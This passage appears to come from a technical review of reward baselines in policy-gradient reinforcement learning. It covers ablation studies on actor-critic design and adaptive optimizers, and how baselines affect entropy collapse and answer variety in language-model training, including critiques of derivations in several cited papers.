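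Raileanu and Fergus's algorithm, DAAC, uses separate networks and trains the policy network to predict advantages instead of values, since advantages depend less on the length of a level. A second version, IDAAC, also discourages features that reveal how far an episode has progressed. They trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 games for 25 million steps, with ten runs per method, and tested them on new levels. Scores are scaled so that ordinary PPO gets 100.

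| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with shared layers | 100 | 100 |
| Phasic Policy Gradient, an earlier method that separates the two objectives | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

The earlier method did better on the training levels but worse on new ones, which suggests that the gain on new levels was not simply due to faster learning. In further tests on four games, agents generalized less well when the policy network predicted values, even with a separate critic. They also generalized less well when one network predicted both values and advantages.

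Raileanu and Fergus also found that PPO agents trained on more levels had less accurate critics but did better on new levels. This is weaker evidence for their explanation, because more training levels could cause both results.

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found that PPO with separate policy and critic networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. Compared with shared features, the separate policy's features contained 20 percent less information about which training level the agent was in, while the separate critic's contained 35 percent more. Separation improved scores on both training and new levels, although Raileanu and Fergus had cited evidence that separation alone makes training much worse. The benefit probably depends on details of the set-up.

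Garcin and colleagues also found that a completely separate critic can influence which data the policy collects. When they gave the critic an extra training objective, the policy often began to visit situations more informative for that objective. This usually lowered performance. The critic could affect the policy only through the advantages, but these used its predictions both as a baseline and in place of later rewards, so the result does not show that the baseline alone was responsible.

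*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes interference in networks shared by the policy and critic as a trade-off. The features may suit prediction better than action if the critic's objective dominates, and the critic may become inaccurate if the policy's does. The problem does not arise in GRPO, which has no critic, or in systems such as *T1*, whose critic is a separate model.

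### Adaptive optimizers

The textbook proof concerns the gradient, but most neural-network training does not apply the gradient directly. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. It then moves the parameter by roughly

step size × average gradient / √(average squared gradient).

Dividing the gradient by the square root of its average square makes the expected step depend on the baseline, because the average square includes the variance. In the earlier problem with two equally likely actions and rewards of 1 and 0, the mean gradient is 0.25 under every baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the gradient has no noise and the expected step is 0.25/0.25, or one step size. With a baseline of −1, the average squared gradient is 0.625 and the expected step is 0.25/√0.625, or about 0.32 step sizes.

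With several parameters, the direction of the update can also change, because Adam rescales each parameter's update by that parameter's own gradient noise. The next table shows the three-armed bandit at its usual starting policy, with one sample per update. Its values are calculated as if the policy stayed fixed long enough for Adam's running averages to settle.

| Arm | Expected gradient, any baseline | Rescaled, baseline 0 | Rescaled, baseline 1 |
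|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +0.005 | +0.07 | +0.97 |
| Middle | +0.072 | +0.34 | +0.50 |
| Worthless | −0.078 | −0.35 | −0.53 |

With a baseline of 0, the middle arm gains on the best arm, as it does under the plain gradient, but with a baseline of 1, the best arm gains on the middle arm. At a baseline of 1, pulling the best arm gives an advantage of zero, and pulling either other arm slightly raises the best arm's preference. The gradient for that preference is tiny but never changes sign, so Adam enlarges it. At a baseline of 0, the gradient has the same average but is very noisy, because the average comes from rare, large increases.

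Large batches weaken the effect. With 200 samples per update and a baseline of 0, the best arm's rescaled step rises from 0.07 to 0.71. As the noise averages out, every parameter's step approaches plus or minus one step size, regardless of the baseline.

Normalizing advantages can have a similar effect. Tucker and colleagues describe dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation as an adaptive learning rate, since it makes steps smaller when advantages vary widely.

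In language model training, the usual baseline, the mean reward, may leave considerable noise in the gradient estimate. Han and Hu point out that longer answers have larger gradients and that length tends to correlate with reward. The mean reward can therefore be far from the baseline that minimizes variance. With an adaptive optimizer, the extra noise affects the average step as well as its variance.

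## What large ablation studies in deep reinforcement learning found

The clearest results about baselines come from bandits and small grids. For neural networks, much of the evidence comes from ablation studies, in which researchers remove or change parts of an algorithm and measure how well the trained agents perform. In these studies, removing the baseline sometimes greatly reduced performance and sometimes made no visible difference, while rescaling the advantages usually had little effect. Few of the large studies varied the baseline alone.

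### Training with and without a baseline

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, measured how noisy gradient estimates are in practice and how much a learned baseline helps. They trained agents to control simulated robots with PPO and with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the earlier method that PPO simplifies. Implementations of both typically estimate each gradient from about 2,000 steps of experience. For a given policy, Ilyas and colleagues made ten such estimates and compared them with a nearly exact gradient, which took up to ten million steps to compute. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

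The estimates agreed poorly with the nearly exact gradient, especially on harder tasks and later in training. Sometimes their similarity to it was zero or negative, although the agents kept improving. A typical single update was therefore far from the exact one, but the noise can still average out over many small steps, which is the assumption behind the small-step argument.

Ilyas and colleagues compared gradient estimates computed with no baseline, with the learned value network, and with a much more accurate value function fitted to five million steps from the current policy. The accurate value function made the estimates much more consistent. When each estimate used 2,000 steps, the value network made them only slightly more consistent than no baseline did. The network's predictions fitted their training targets well but were off by about 50 percent from the true values. Even so, agents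 trained without a baseline earned little more than a tenth of the reward earned by agents trained with the value network.

A small reduction in noise seems a weak explanation for a nearly tenfold difference. Ilyas and colleagues asked whether the value network does more than reduce variance. They also reported that more accurate gradient estimates can require smaller steps and lead to degenerate behaviour, which is hard to explain if less noise is always better.

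However, they mentioned the tenfold difference only in passing, without a plot or the number of runs. Their algorithms also use the value network's estimates in place of later rewards, so removing the network probably changed more than the baseline. PPO also made ten passes over each batch, so the baseline could change the expected update through clipping. The result shows that the value network matters a great deal in these systems, but it doesn't show which of the network's effects is responsible.

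Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, compared training with and without a baseline in a much smaller problem. A small network bids in five successive auctions against a competitor who always bids 5. Lower bids lose, and the most profitable bids are just above 5. The policy starts with bids around 10 and should learn to lower them. If an update lowers them too far, the policy loses every auction and all its returns are zero. REINFORCE without a baseline then makes no update, so the policy stays where it is.

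A positive baseline can help before the policy stops winning, because it gives samples with zero return a negative advantage and so makes them less likely. Once the policy has stopped winning, its value is also zero, so an accurate baseline gives the losing bids an advantage of zero and is of little use.

Kumar and colleagues tried several step sizes and two functions for converting the network's output into a bid, with three runs per setting. In the table, "high" means an average reward of at least 5, out of a possible 25, over the last 100 updates.

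| Output function | Step size | Without a baseline | With a learned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off at zero | 10⁻⁷ | 3 collapsed | 3 collapsed |
| Cut off at zero | 10⁻⁶ | 2 collapsed, 1 stayed low | 2 collapsed, 1 stayed low |
| Cut off at zero | 10⁻⁵ | 3 never learned | 3 never learned |
| Smooth | 10⁻⁵ | 3 high, with frequent drops | 3 high, with far fewer drops |
| Smooth | 10⁻⁴ | 2 collapsed, 1 never learned | 2 never learned, 1 broke down numerically |
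| Cut off at zero | Adaptive, three settings | 9 high | 9 high |

The baseline clearly helped in only one row, where it made training steadier without changing how any run ended. When the steps were ten times larger, training failed even with the baseline.

The adaptive rule rescales every update to about the same length, and under this rule training succeeded in every run, with or without a baseline. The comparison is partly confounded because the rule limits the combined update of the policy and the value network, so a learned baseline uses up part of the permitted length. When Kumar and colleagues combined adaptive steps with the smooth output function, the version with a baseline learned more slowly at the smallest setting, and one of its three runs stayed at a low reward.

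Three runs can reveal only large effects. If 20 percent of runs without a baseline failed, a set of three runs would still include no failures about half the time.

A critic's errors can do much more harm when its predictions replace later rewards, as the same experiments show. With adaptive steps and the smooth output function, none of the REINFORCE runs collapsed, but five of the nine runs with such a critic did. Near the collapse of another run, Kumar and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with nearly exact ones. In the situation they examined, a bid just above 5 was worth about 15 and a losing bid about 10, but the critic's predictions implied values of about −5 and 0, so the updates favoured the losing bid. An error in an ordinary baseline cannot reverse the order of two actions, because the algorithm subtracts the same number from both.

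Removing the baseline does not always hurt language models either. In the strictly on-policy comparison described earlier, a baseline of 0 did about as well on single attempts as the group mean. This is one of the cleanest tests available because only the baseline differed.

### Changing how the algorithm computes advantages

Most ablation studies keep some kind of baseline and vary the details around it. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) did this in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, building more than 50 design choices into a single program and training over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots.

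Because design choices can interact, the researchers varied related choices together and kept the rest close to standard PPO settings. To study advantage estimation, they drew 4,000 random combinations for each of five robots and trained three agents with each combination, or 60,000 agents in all. They scored each agent by its average return over evaluations spread throughout training, and each combination by the median score of its three agents. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of the scores of all combinations that included it, which is roughly the score a developer could expect from the best of 20 random attempts at tuning the other choices.

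| Design choice | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Combining return estimates over several time spans, instead of using one fixed span | Better |
| Normalizing advantages within each small batch | Little effect |
| Normalizing the value network's targets | Crucial on two robots, slightly helpful on two, harmful on one |
| Clipping changes in the value network's predictions | Worse |
| Separate networks for policy and value | Better on four of the five robots |
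| Recomputing advantages before each pass over the data | Better than reusing old ones |

Every agent in these experiments had a learned value function. The closest equivalent to shifting the baseline is advantage normalization, which subtracts the mean of the advantages and then divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is the same as shifting the baseline by an equal amount in every state. For example, if a critic underestimates every value by 0.05, subtracting the mean cancels the error.

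The small effect of normalization suggests that uniform errors of the size seen in these experiments did little harm. This result is weaker evidence about large shifts like those Chung and colleagues tested in gridworlds. A critic that learns from the agent's own returns usually keeps the average advantage fairly close to zero, so normalization may have had little to correct.

These robots may also be poorly suited to detecting a baseline's effect on exploration. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that rewarding the policy for higher entropy gave no significant benefit on four of the five, and suggested that a careful choice of the initial policy already ensured enough exploration. If so, a baseline that helps by keeping the policy exploring would show little benefit there.

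The value network clearly affected the results, but the experiments cannot separate its use as a baseline from its use in estimating returns. In the experiment on advantage estimation, the program collected experience in fragments of 8 to 32 steps, while an episode could last 1,000. At the end of each fragment, the value network's prediction replaced the rest of the return. A better value network could therefore have helped by reducing the bias in the returns rather than by providing a better baseline. Andrychowicz and colleagues were unsure why normalizing the value targets mattered so much, and suspected that it changed how fast the value network learned.

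*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that comparisons between algorithms can easily mislead. The standard PPO code contained nine modifications that the paper introducing PPO barely described or left out, such as rescaling rewards and reducing the step size during training. Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four of these modifications on two robots. Reward scaling, the initial network weights and the step-size schedule each had a significant effect. They did not list the fourth, clipping the value network's predictions, among the modifications that mattered.

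They then trained PPO and TRPO with and without the modifications, using at least 80 agents for each average:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the modifications | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the modifications | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the modifications | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Hopper, the modifications raised PPO's average reward by 17 percent and TRPO's by 21 percent. Switching between the two algorithms changed average reward by at most 5 percent when both had the modifications or both lacked them.

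All four versions use a learned value baseline, so differences of this size can arise without changing the type of baseline. If one published method outperforms another that uses a different baseline, something other than the baseline may explain the entire difference. Tucker and colleagues had found the same problem with action-dependent baselines, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* now teaches more generally that "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

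### Performance ceilings and efficiency

Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged returns over the whole of training, so their score does not distinguish fast learning from a good final policy. An agent that earns 2,000 throughout gets the same score as one that climbs steadily from 0 to 4,000. This seriously limits their results as evidence about what training converges to.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated the two. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip. Most of them trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 updates, they measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems that they had held out from the training set. They then fitted this curve to the results:

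*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the compute used so far, *R*₀ is the starting score, and *A* is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches as compute grows. The other two numbers describe efficiency. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises.

Training with a larger batch size had a higher fitted ceiling but approached it more slowly. The ceiling was 0.610 with a batch size of 768 and 0.645 with 2,048, but the curves imply that after 10,000 GPU-hours, the smaller-batch run had made 93 percent of its total gain and the larger-batch run only 46 percent. Khatri and colleagues observed that small batches can look better at first and fall behind later.

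A short experiment can therefore rank two methods in the wrong order. Khatri and colleagues mention a smaller study by Zihe Liu and others (2025), in which a simple recipe outperformed GRPO on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They point out that the study did not examine how the methods scale.

Khatri and colleagues classify advantage normalization as a choice that mainly affects efficiency and does not considerably change the performance ceiling. They compared three versions, all of which first subtract the mean reward of the answers to a prompt. One then divides by the standard deviation for that prompt, as GRPO does, another divides by the standard deviation for the whole batch, and the third does not divide at all. The three performed similarly in runs of up to about 4,000 GPU-hours, and they chose the batch version, which they judged marginally better. When they switched their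 final recipe from the batch version to the prompt version in a run of 16,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling stayed within 0.02, the margin of error they had estimated from three identical runs.

Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation changes the direction of the expected update, but this made no measurable difference to the final score in these experiments.

Every version used the group mean, so the result does not show that the baseline leaves the ceiling unchanged. Khatri and colleagues came closer to testing the baseline in another experiment, where they varied the number of answers per prompt while keeping the total number of answers per batch fixed. More answers per prompt make the group mean a more accurate estimate of the value. The third column of the table gives the group mean's typical error for a prompt that the model solves half the time, with rewards of 1 and −1.

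| Answers per prompt | Prompts per batch | Typical error of the group mean | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 0.35 | 0.585 |
| 16 | 48 | 0.25 | 0.610 |
| 24 | 32 | 0.20 | 0.590 |
| 32 | 24 | 0.18 | 0.595 |

Halving the error in the baseline had no clear effect on the ceiling. The differences showed no trend and were about as large as the random variation between runs. But the number of prompts fell as the number of answers rose, so a benefit from the better baseline could have offset the harm from fewer prompts. The experiment also changed only the baseline's accuracy and not its average level, which matters more in the theories of premature commitment.

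Other choices did change the ceiling. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing a PPO-style clipped loss with either of two newer losses also raised it substantially. With the PPO-style loss, a higher clipping limit on probability increases raised the ceiling up to a point and then lowered it.

All three choices affect how the algorithm handles the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. Greater precision, for example, reduces the mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model. Reused data and clipped ratios also allow a baseline to change the expected update. Khatri and colleagues trained on samples up to eight updates old, so shifting the baseline might have affected their ceilings too, but they did not test this. Arnal and colleagues shifted the baseline while training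 on samples up to 250 updates old and found that a small increase could make training collapse.

Whether a choice changes the performance ceiling also depends on the rest of the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed the extra precision from their final recipe, or brought back the PPO-style loss, the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model hardly changed. The baseline might likewise affect the ceiling in one recipe and not in another.

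A fitted ceiling also differs from the limit in a convergence theorem. In the earlier bandit simulation with a plateau of about 8 million iterations, a curve fitted to the first 5 million would have put the ceiling at the second-best action's reward. In the language-model runs, curves fitted to the first half of training predicted the second half well, so they are a good guide to what a developer can achieve with a realistic budget. But they can't rule out a later improvement after a long plateau.

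### Failures and differences that the scores can hide

Several effects described in earlier sections change the share of runs that end at an inferior policy, and some of these studies would have trouble detecting that. Suppose one baseline causes 20 percent of runs to fail. The study by Andrychowicz and colleagues uses the median of three agents, which would be a failure only if at least two of them failed, or about 10 percent of the time. Using the 95th percentile of all combinations would hide most of those cases too.

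Khatri and colleagues repeated their main recipe three times, but they generally judged each alternative by a single run because long runs take a lot of compute. A method that fails in 20 percent of runs has an 80 percent chance of showing no problem in a single run.

Engstrom and colleagues reported averages over at least 80 agents, so rare failures would lower them. But a lower average could also come from slightly worse performance in every run. If 10 percent of agents earn nothing, the average falls by as much as it would if every agent earned 10 percent less.

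Algorithms that earn similar rewards can also differ in how they train. Engstrom and colleagues trained a version of PPO without its clipped objective, which many researchers regarded as the main reason for PPO's success. With the other code modifications tuned for it, this version earned an average of 831 on Humanoid, compared with 806 for standard PPO. They also measured how far each update moved the policy. With standard PPO, the distance rose until about halfway through training and then fell, but without the code modifications it kept rising. They noted that whether an algorithm keeps its updates within a set distance is "not directly observable from the final rewards".

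Finally, a score on one set of problems may not predict behaviour on another. In some of the small-batch runs by Khatri and colleagues, scores on held-out problems from the training collection kept improving after scores on separate benchmarks had stalled. Raileanu and Fergus found similarly that in video games, the method with the highest score on the training levels was not the best on new ones. If two baselines produced policies that differed only in situations not seen in training, their average returns during training would be the same.

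## Baselines and the loss of variety in language-model training

If low baselines make a policy commit early, a language model should settle on a few answers when trained with a low baseline and keep giving varied ones when trained with a high baseline. Several experiments show this pattern. However, the main attempted proof contains an error, and the clearest experiments reuse data, which allows a baseline to change the expected update.

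### Entropy collapse and entropy explosion

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. During this training, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities often falls very low, which researchers call entropy collapse. The model then stops finding new lines of reasoning and may settle on an inferior policy, according to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, which attributes the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages.

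*UloRL* (2025) attributes the loss of entropy to a narrower group of tokens, those in correct answers that the model already predicts with high confidence. When the trainer skipped those tokens, entropy rose in all three models tested. This makes sense because raising the probability of a likely token concentrates the policy, while raising the probability of an unlikely one can spread it out.

Entropy can fall under any baseline. Suppose a model gives one correct solution 40 percent of the time, another 20 percent, and wrong answers otherwise. If each solution has its own parameter, the exact softmax gradient raises the common solution's parameter twice as fast as the rare one's. Entropy can also fall without data reuse, and *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) proposes a remedy for entropy collapse in strictly on-policy training.

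The opposite failure is entropy explosion, in which the policy becomes so random that learning stalls. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, observed it when training Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Entropy jumped between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and unstable after step 100, while accuracy levelled off. Most of the increase in entropy came from answers with negative advantages.

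### Replacing the group mean with a quantile

Wu and colleagues blame both failures on the group mean and replace it with a quantile of the group's rewards. The *K*-quantile is the lowest reward that at least a fraction *K* of the answers score at or below. When rewards are 0 or 1, it is 0 if at least a fraction *K* of the answers are wrong, and 1 otherwise. With their usual *K* of 0.4, the baseline is 0 on prompts with a success rate of up to 60 percent and 1 on easier prompts.

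The table shows the advantages for a group of ten answers, before the algorithm divides them by the standard deviation.

| Correct answers | Group mean: correct, wrong | Quantile: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | +0.7, −0.3 | +1, 0 |
| 8 of 10 | +0.2, −0.8 | 0, −1 |

The model learns only from its rare successes on hard prompts and its remaining failures on easy ones. In the experiments, about 80 percent of answers had an advantage of zero.

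Wu and colleagues argue that unusually high rewards can raise the mean above the rewards of competent answers, which penalizes those answers. This can happen with graded rewards, but when rewards are 0 or 1, subtracting the mean never gives a correct answer a negative advantage.

They tested the quantile with several existing methods. Clip-Higher is DAPO's raised clipping limit, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrain the token updates that reduce entropy most, and GSPO clips whole answers instead of tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with the group mean and with the quantile.

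| Model and method | One attempt | Within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Clip-Higher | 39.7 → 48.2 | 71.2 → 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Clip-Cov | 42.4 → 46.0 | 68.6 → 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, KL-Cov | 44.9 → 44.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, GSPO | 43.8 → 47.5 | 67.9 → 71.7 |

The quantile baseline also improved all eight corresponding results on the 2025 AIME, by 0.1 to 5.8 points, while results on the easier AMC competition changed by less than 3 points. When used with Clip-Higher, the quantile baseline lowered entropy without reducing the success rate within 16 attempts.

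Wu and colleagues also varied *K* on the 8-billion-parameter model. A *K* of 0.8 sets the baseline to 1 on every prompt with a success rate above 20 percent. With this setting, entropy rose, answers became longer and accuracy levelled off early. With a *K* of 0.2, entropy stayed low and accuracy improved only a little. A higher baseline therefore kept the policy more spread out in this algorithm.

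### The error in the derivation

Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that the change in entropy after one update always increases with the baseline. They treat each whole answer as one action and start from a standard approximation for small updates to a softmax policy:

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π(*a*), change in θ(*a*)).

Entropy falls when the actions that are already likely gain the most. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) applied this general formula to the measured changes in language models between checkpoints, and it predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases.

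The problem is what Wu and colleagues substitute for the change in θ(*a*). They use the step size times π(*a*) × (*r*(*a*) − *b*), which covers only the updates in which the policy samples *a* itself. Each time the policy samples another action, the softmax update also changes θ(*a*), in the opposite direction. Averaged over all samples, this second part is

−π(*a*) × Σ π(*k*) × (*r*(*k*) − *b*) = −π(*a*) × (*V* − *b*),

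where *V* is the policy's average reward. Adding the two parts gives

π(*a*) × (*r*(*a*) − *V*),

which does not contain the baseline. To first order, the expected change in entropy is therefore the same for every baseline. The formula used in the proof is correct only when *b* equals *V*, because the missing part is then zero.

Suppose the policy gives a correct answer 80 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent. The changes in entropy, in multiples of the step size, are:

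| Baseline | Formula used in the proof | Exact softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.18 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

Wu and colleagues adapted their formula from Ganqu Cui and others (2025). *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) criticizes Cui's paper for a different reason, that it treats different states as equivalent. The missing term would be an error even for a single prompt.

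The textbook proof that the baseline cancels in expectation also applies to a neural network whose weights affect many answers. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected update for a prompt is ∇*p* under every baseline, where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. Learning only from successes therefore has the same expected update on fresh data as learning only from failures. If the group is large, dividing by the standard deviation scales this update by the same factor whether the baseline is the group mean or the quantile.

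In small groups, the quantile depends slightly on the answer being scored. Without the division by the standard deviation, this dependence shrinks the expected update by a fraction equal to the probability that the other answers fall exactly at the threshold. For ten answers and a *K* of 0.4, the reduction is 25 percent at a success rate of 60 percent and practically zero at 10 percent. The reduction changes how much each prompt counts, but not the direction of that prompt's update.

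### What could cause the effect in practice

The proof fails because of its approximation, but in the experiments a baseline can affect entropy in other ways. Wu and colleagues divided each batch of 512 into mini-batches of 32, so each batch served for several updates. Lowering the upper clipping limit from 1.28 to 1.20 reduced DAPO's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 39.7 to 32.3 percent. Clipping has almost no effect on fresh data, so this drop would be very unlikely if each batch served for only one update.

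The best way to change the advantages also depended on the clipping limit. Ignoring wrong answers on hard prompts gave nearly the full benefit of the quantile baseline under the looser limit, but ignoring correct answers on easy prompts helped more under the tighter one.

Sampling noise is another possible cause, and the quantile baseline generally increases it. On a prompt with a 30 percent success rate, the average squared advantage is 0.30 with a baseline of 0 and 0.21 with the mean. More noise can change which answers a run reinforces early, and it also changes an adaptive optimizer's average step.

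Reusing data does not by itself explain why higher baselines go with higher entropy. In the earlier analysis of unclipped training on fixed data, a low baseline pulled the policy towards the old policy and so preserved its variety. If the same effect is present here, another effect must outweigh it. Wu and colleagues did not repeat their comparison in strictly on-policy training, so their results do not show which cause matters most.

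### How a shifted baseline reweights successes and failures

*Don't Let Gains FADE* compares more than two dozen ways of computing advantages by the total weight each gives to correct and wrong answers. If the baseline is the mean plus δ, the correct answers to a prompt have a total weight of *p*(1 − *p* − δ) and the wrong ones (1 − *p*)(*p* + δ). For a success rate of 30 percent:

| Baseline | Weight of correct answers | Weight of wrong answers | Expected update on fresh data |
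|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | ∇*p* |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.14 | ∇*p* |
| 0.3, the mean | 0.21 | 0.21 | ∇*p* |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.28 | ∇*p* |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | ∇*p* |

The large difference between the weights does not change the expected update. The paper nevertheless derives a first-order effect on entropy, a "drift" equal to the product of the step size, the entropy and the difference between the two weights.

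This term has two problems. First, in the formula, extra weight on correct answers raises entropy, but the text describes it as speeding up collapse. Second, the drift comes from an approximation that the paper calls exact for the natural gradient. Yu and colleagues give the natural-gradient result as −Cov(log π, advantage) times the step size, and adding a constant to every advantage does not change the covariance.

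The paper's measurements do not depend on this derivation. In its runs on programming problems, methods that gave more weight to correct answers relative to wrong ones ended with lower entropy. But entropy did not correlate with the share of problems solved within 100 attempts.

One method doubled the weight of wrong answers. This kept entropy high, but about 90 percent of the change in the model's parameters was in the output layer, compared with less than 10 percent for balanced methods. The trained model solved 60.5 percent of 454 programming problems within 100 attempts, compared with 62.5 percent when the group mean was the baseline. Doubling the weight does more than shift the baseline. With the group mean, wrong answers supply a share *p* of a prompt's expected update on fresh data, so doubling their weight multiplies that update by 1 + *p*. This favours easier prompts, where *p* is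 larger.

The paper recommends FADE, which emphasizes hard prompts at first and gives wrong answers more weight once entropy falls below a target. It solved 68.2 percent within 100 attempts. Because FADE also changes how much each prompt counts, this gain does not measure the effect of a baseline.

The closest comparison of baselines in the paper used a model with 7 billion parameters and the same 454 problems:

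| Training | One attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 42.3% | 52.2% |
| No baseline | 29.4% | 45.3% | 55.8% |
| Group mean | 37.4% | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| Shifted mean | 38.1% | 53.4% | 63.0% |

Removing the baseline clearly hurt results, but this may not be because the baseline was too low. The paper's formulas for this method are consistent with rewards of +1 and −1. With those rewards, a baseline of zero is above the mean reward on any prompt that the model solves less than half the time. Using a shifted mean as the baseline made little difference, which is unsurprising if the runs used the small shift of 0.01 that the paper mentions. All of these runs also used clipping and generated answers while training continued.

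### Success within many attempts

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, using only its correct answers in one version and only its wrong answers in another. The two objectives differ by a constant, so on a reward scale of 0 to 1 they correspond to baselines of 0 and 1. A third version weighted correct answers a tenth as much as wrong ones, which is equivalent to a baseline of 0.91 with slightly larger steps.

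Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and within 256 attempts.

| Training | Equivalent baseline | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.2, 96.9 | 6.1, 46.7 | 41.0, 100 |
| Correct answers only | 0 | 74.1, 91.2 | 11.6, 43.3 | 62.6, 92.5 |
| GRPO | Group mean | 76.3, 95.5 | 10.3, 50.0 | 61.7, 97.5 |
| Correct answers at one tenth | 0.91 | 76.6, 96.7 | 10.6, 56.7 | 62.0, 97.5 |
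| Wrong answers only | 1 | 75.7, 96.9 | 10.0, 53.3 | 60.9, 100 |

The trained models had similar accuracy on one attempt. But within 256 attempts, the model with a baseline of 0 solved fewer problems than the untrained model on all three tests, while the model with a baseline of 1 solved at least as many as the untrained model. Entropy on held-out problems fell quickly with a baseline of 0 and stayed close to its original level with a baseline of 1. The AIME differences are only a few problems, but the MATH results show the same pattern.

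Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the effect of a single sample. Reinforcing a correct answer lowers the probability of every alternative, including other correct ones, while penalizing a wrong answer spreads its probability over the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already are. This is true of individual updates, but the two methods have the same effect when averaged over fresh samples. Their trainer divided batches of 1,024 prompts into mini-batches of 256, so most updates probably used samples from a slightly earlier version of the model. The experiment shows that the baseline can change variety in a common training set-up, but not that it would do so in strictly on-policy training.

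In the strictly on-policy comparison described earlier, accuracy on single attempts was similar with baselines of 0, 1 and the group mean. This is consistent with the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose models also differed little on single attempts.

In *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured variety in strictly on-policy training. They compared GRPO with a baseline that weights each reward by the length of the answer to approximate the minimum-variance baseline. Entropy was similar, and Self-BLEU, which measures how much answers to the same question overlap in wording, differed by less than one point on all three tests. Within 16 attempts, the model trained with the length-weighted baseline solved 85.3 percent of the 2025 AIME problems and the GRPO model solved 81.3 percent, a difference of about one problem. This is a weak test of large shifts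 in the baseline, because the two baselines are close unless length and correctness are strongly related, and GRPO also divided by the standard deviation.

In a separate experiment, making two updates per batch instead of one raised Self-BLEU by 6 to 13 points, even though the two-update version had a small entropy bonus. Reusing data therefore reduced variety far more than changing the baseline did.

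A preliminary experiment with a smaller model suggests that baselines can matter on-policy too. The length-weighted baseline kept entropy higher than a method that normalizes rewards across the whole batch. Differences in noise or step size could explain this, but Hao and colleagues did not separate these effects. They also did not report success within many attempts for these runs.

Preserving variety does not always help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training only on correct answers and training only on wrong ones were about equally effective in areas the model already knew well. On unfamiliar logic tasks, training only on correct answers worked better.

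### Entropy as evidence of a different policy

Yu and colleagues tested how well entropy tracks performance by training models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six methods. They found no consistent relation between entropy and accuracy at either size. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training. Its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0 percent of 500 mathematics problems when choosing the most likely token at each step, compared with 71.8 percent for GRPO.

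But GTPO did lose variety. It solved 89.6 percent of the problems within 64 attempts, compared with 93.0 percent for GRPO and 94.8 percent for the untrained model. Yu and colleagues also grouped valid solutions by strategy and estimated that GTPO retained 85.9 percent of the original number of distinct strategies, the least of the six. An extreme fall in entropy can therefore be a warning sign, even though entropy does not rank methods by accuracy. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) likewise found that models with moderate entropy usually solved more problems when given many attempts.

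The relation is loose partly because average entropy mixes correct and wrong answers. In every model that Yu and colleagues measured, wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones. Suppose the entropy is 0.2 for correct answers and 0.4 for wrong ones. If the success rate rises from 30 to 70 percent, the average falls from 0.34 to 0.26, although neither kind of answer has become less varied. Entropy can also fall because a model words the same solution more uniformly.

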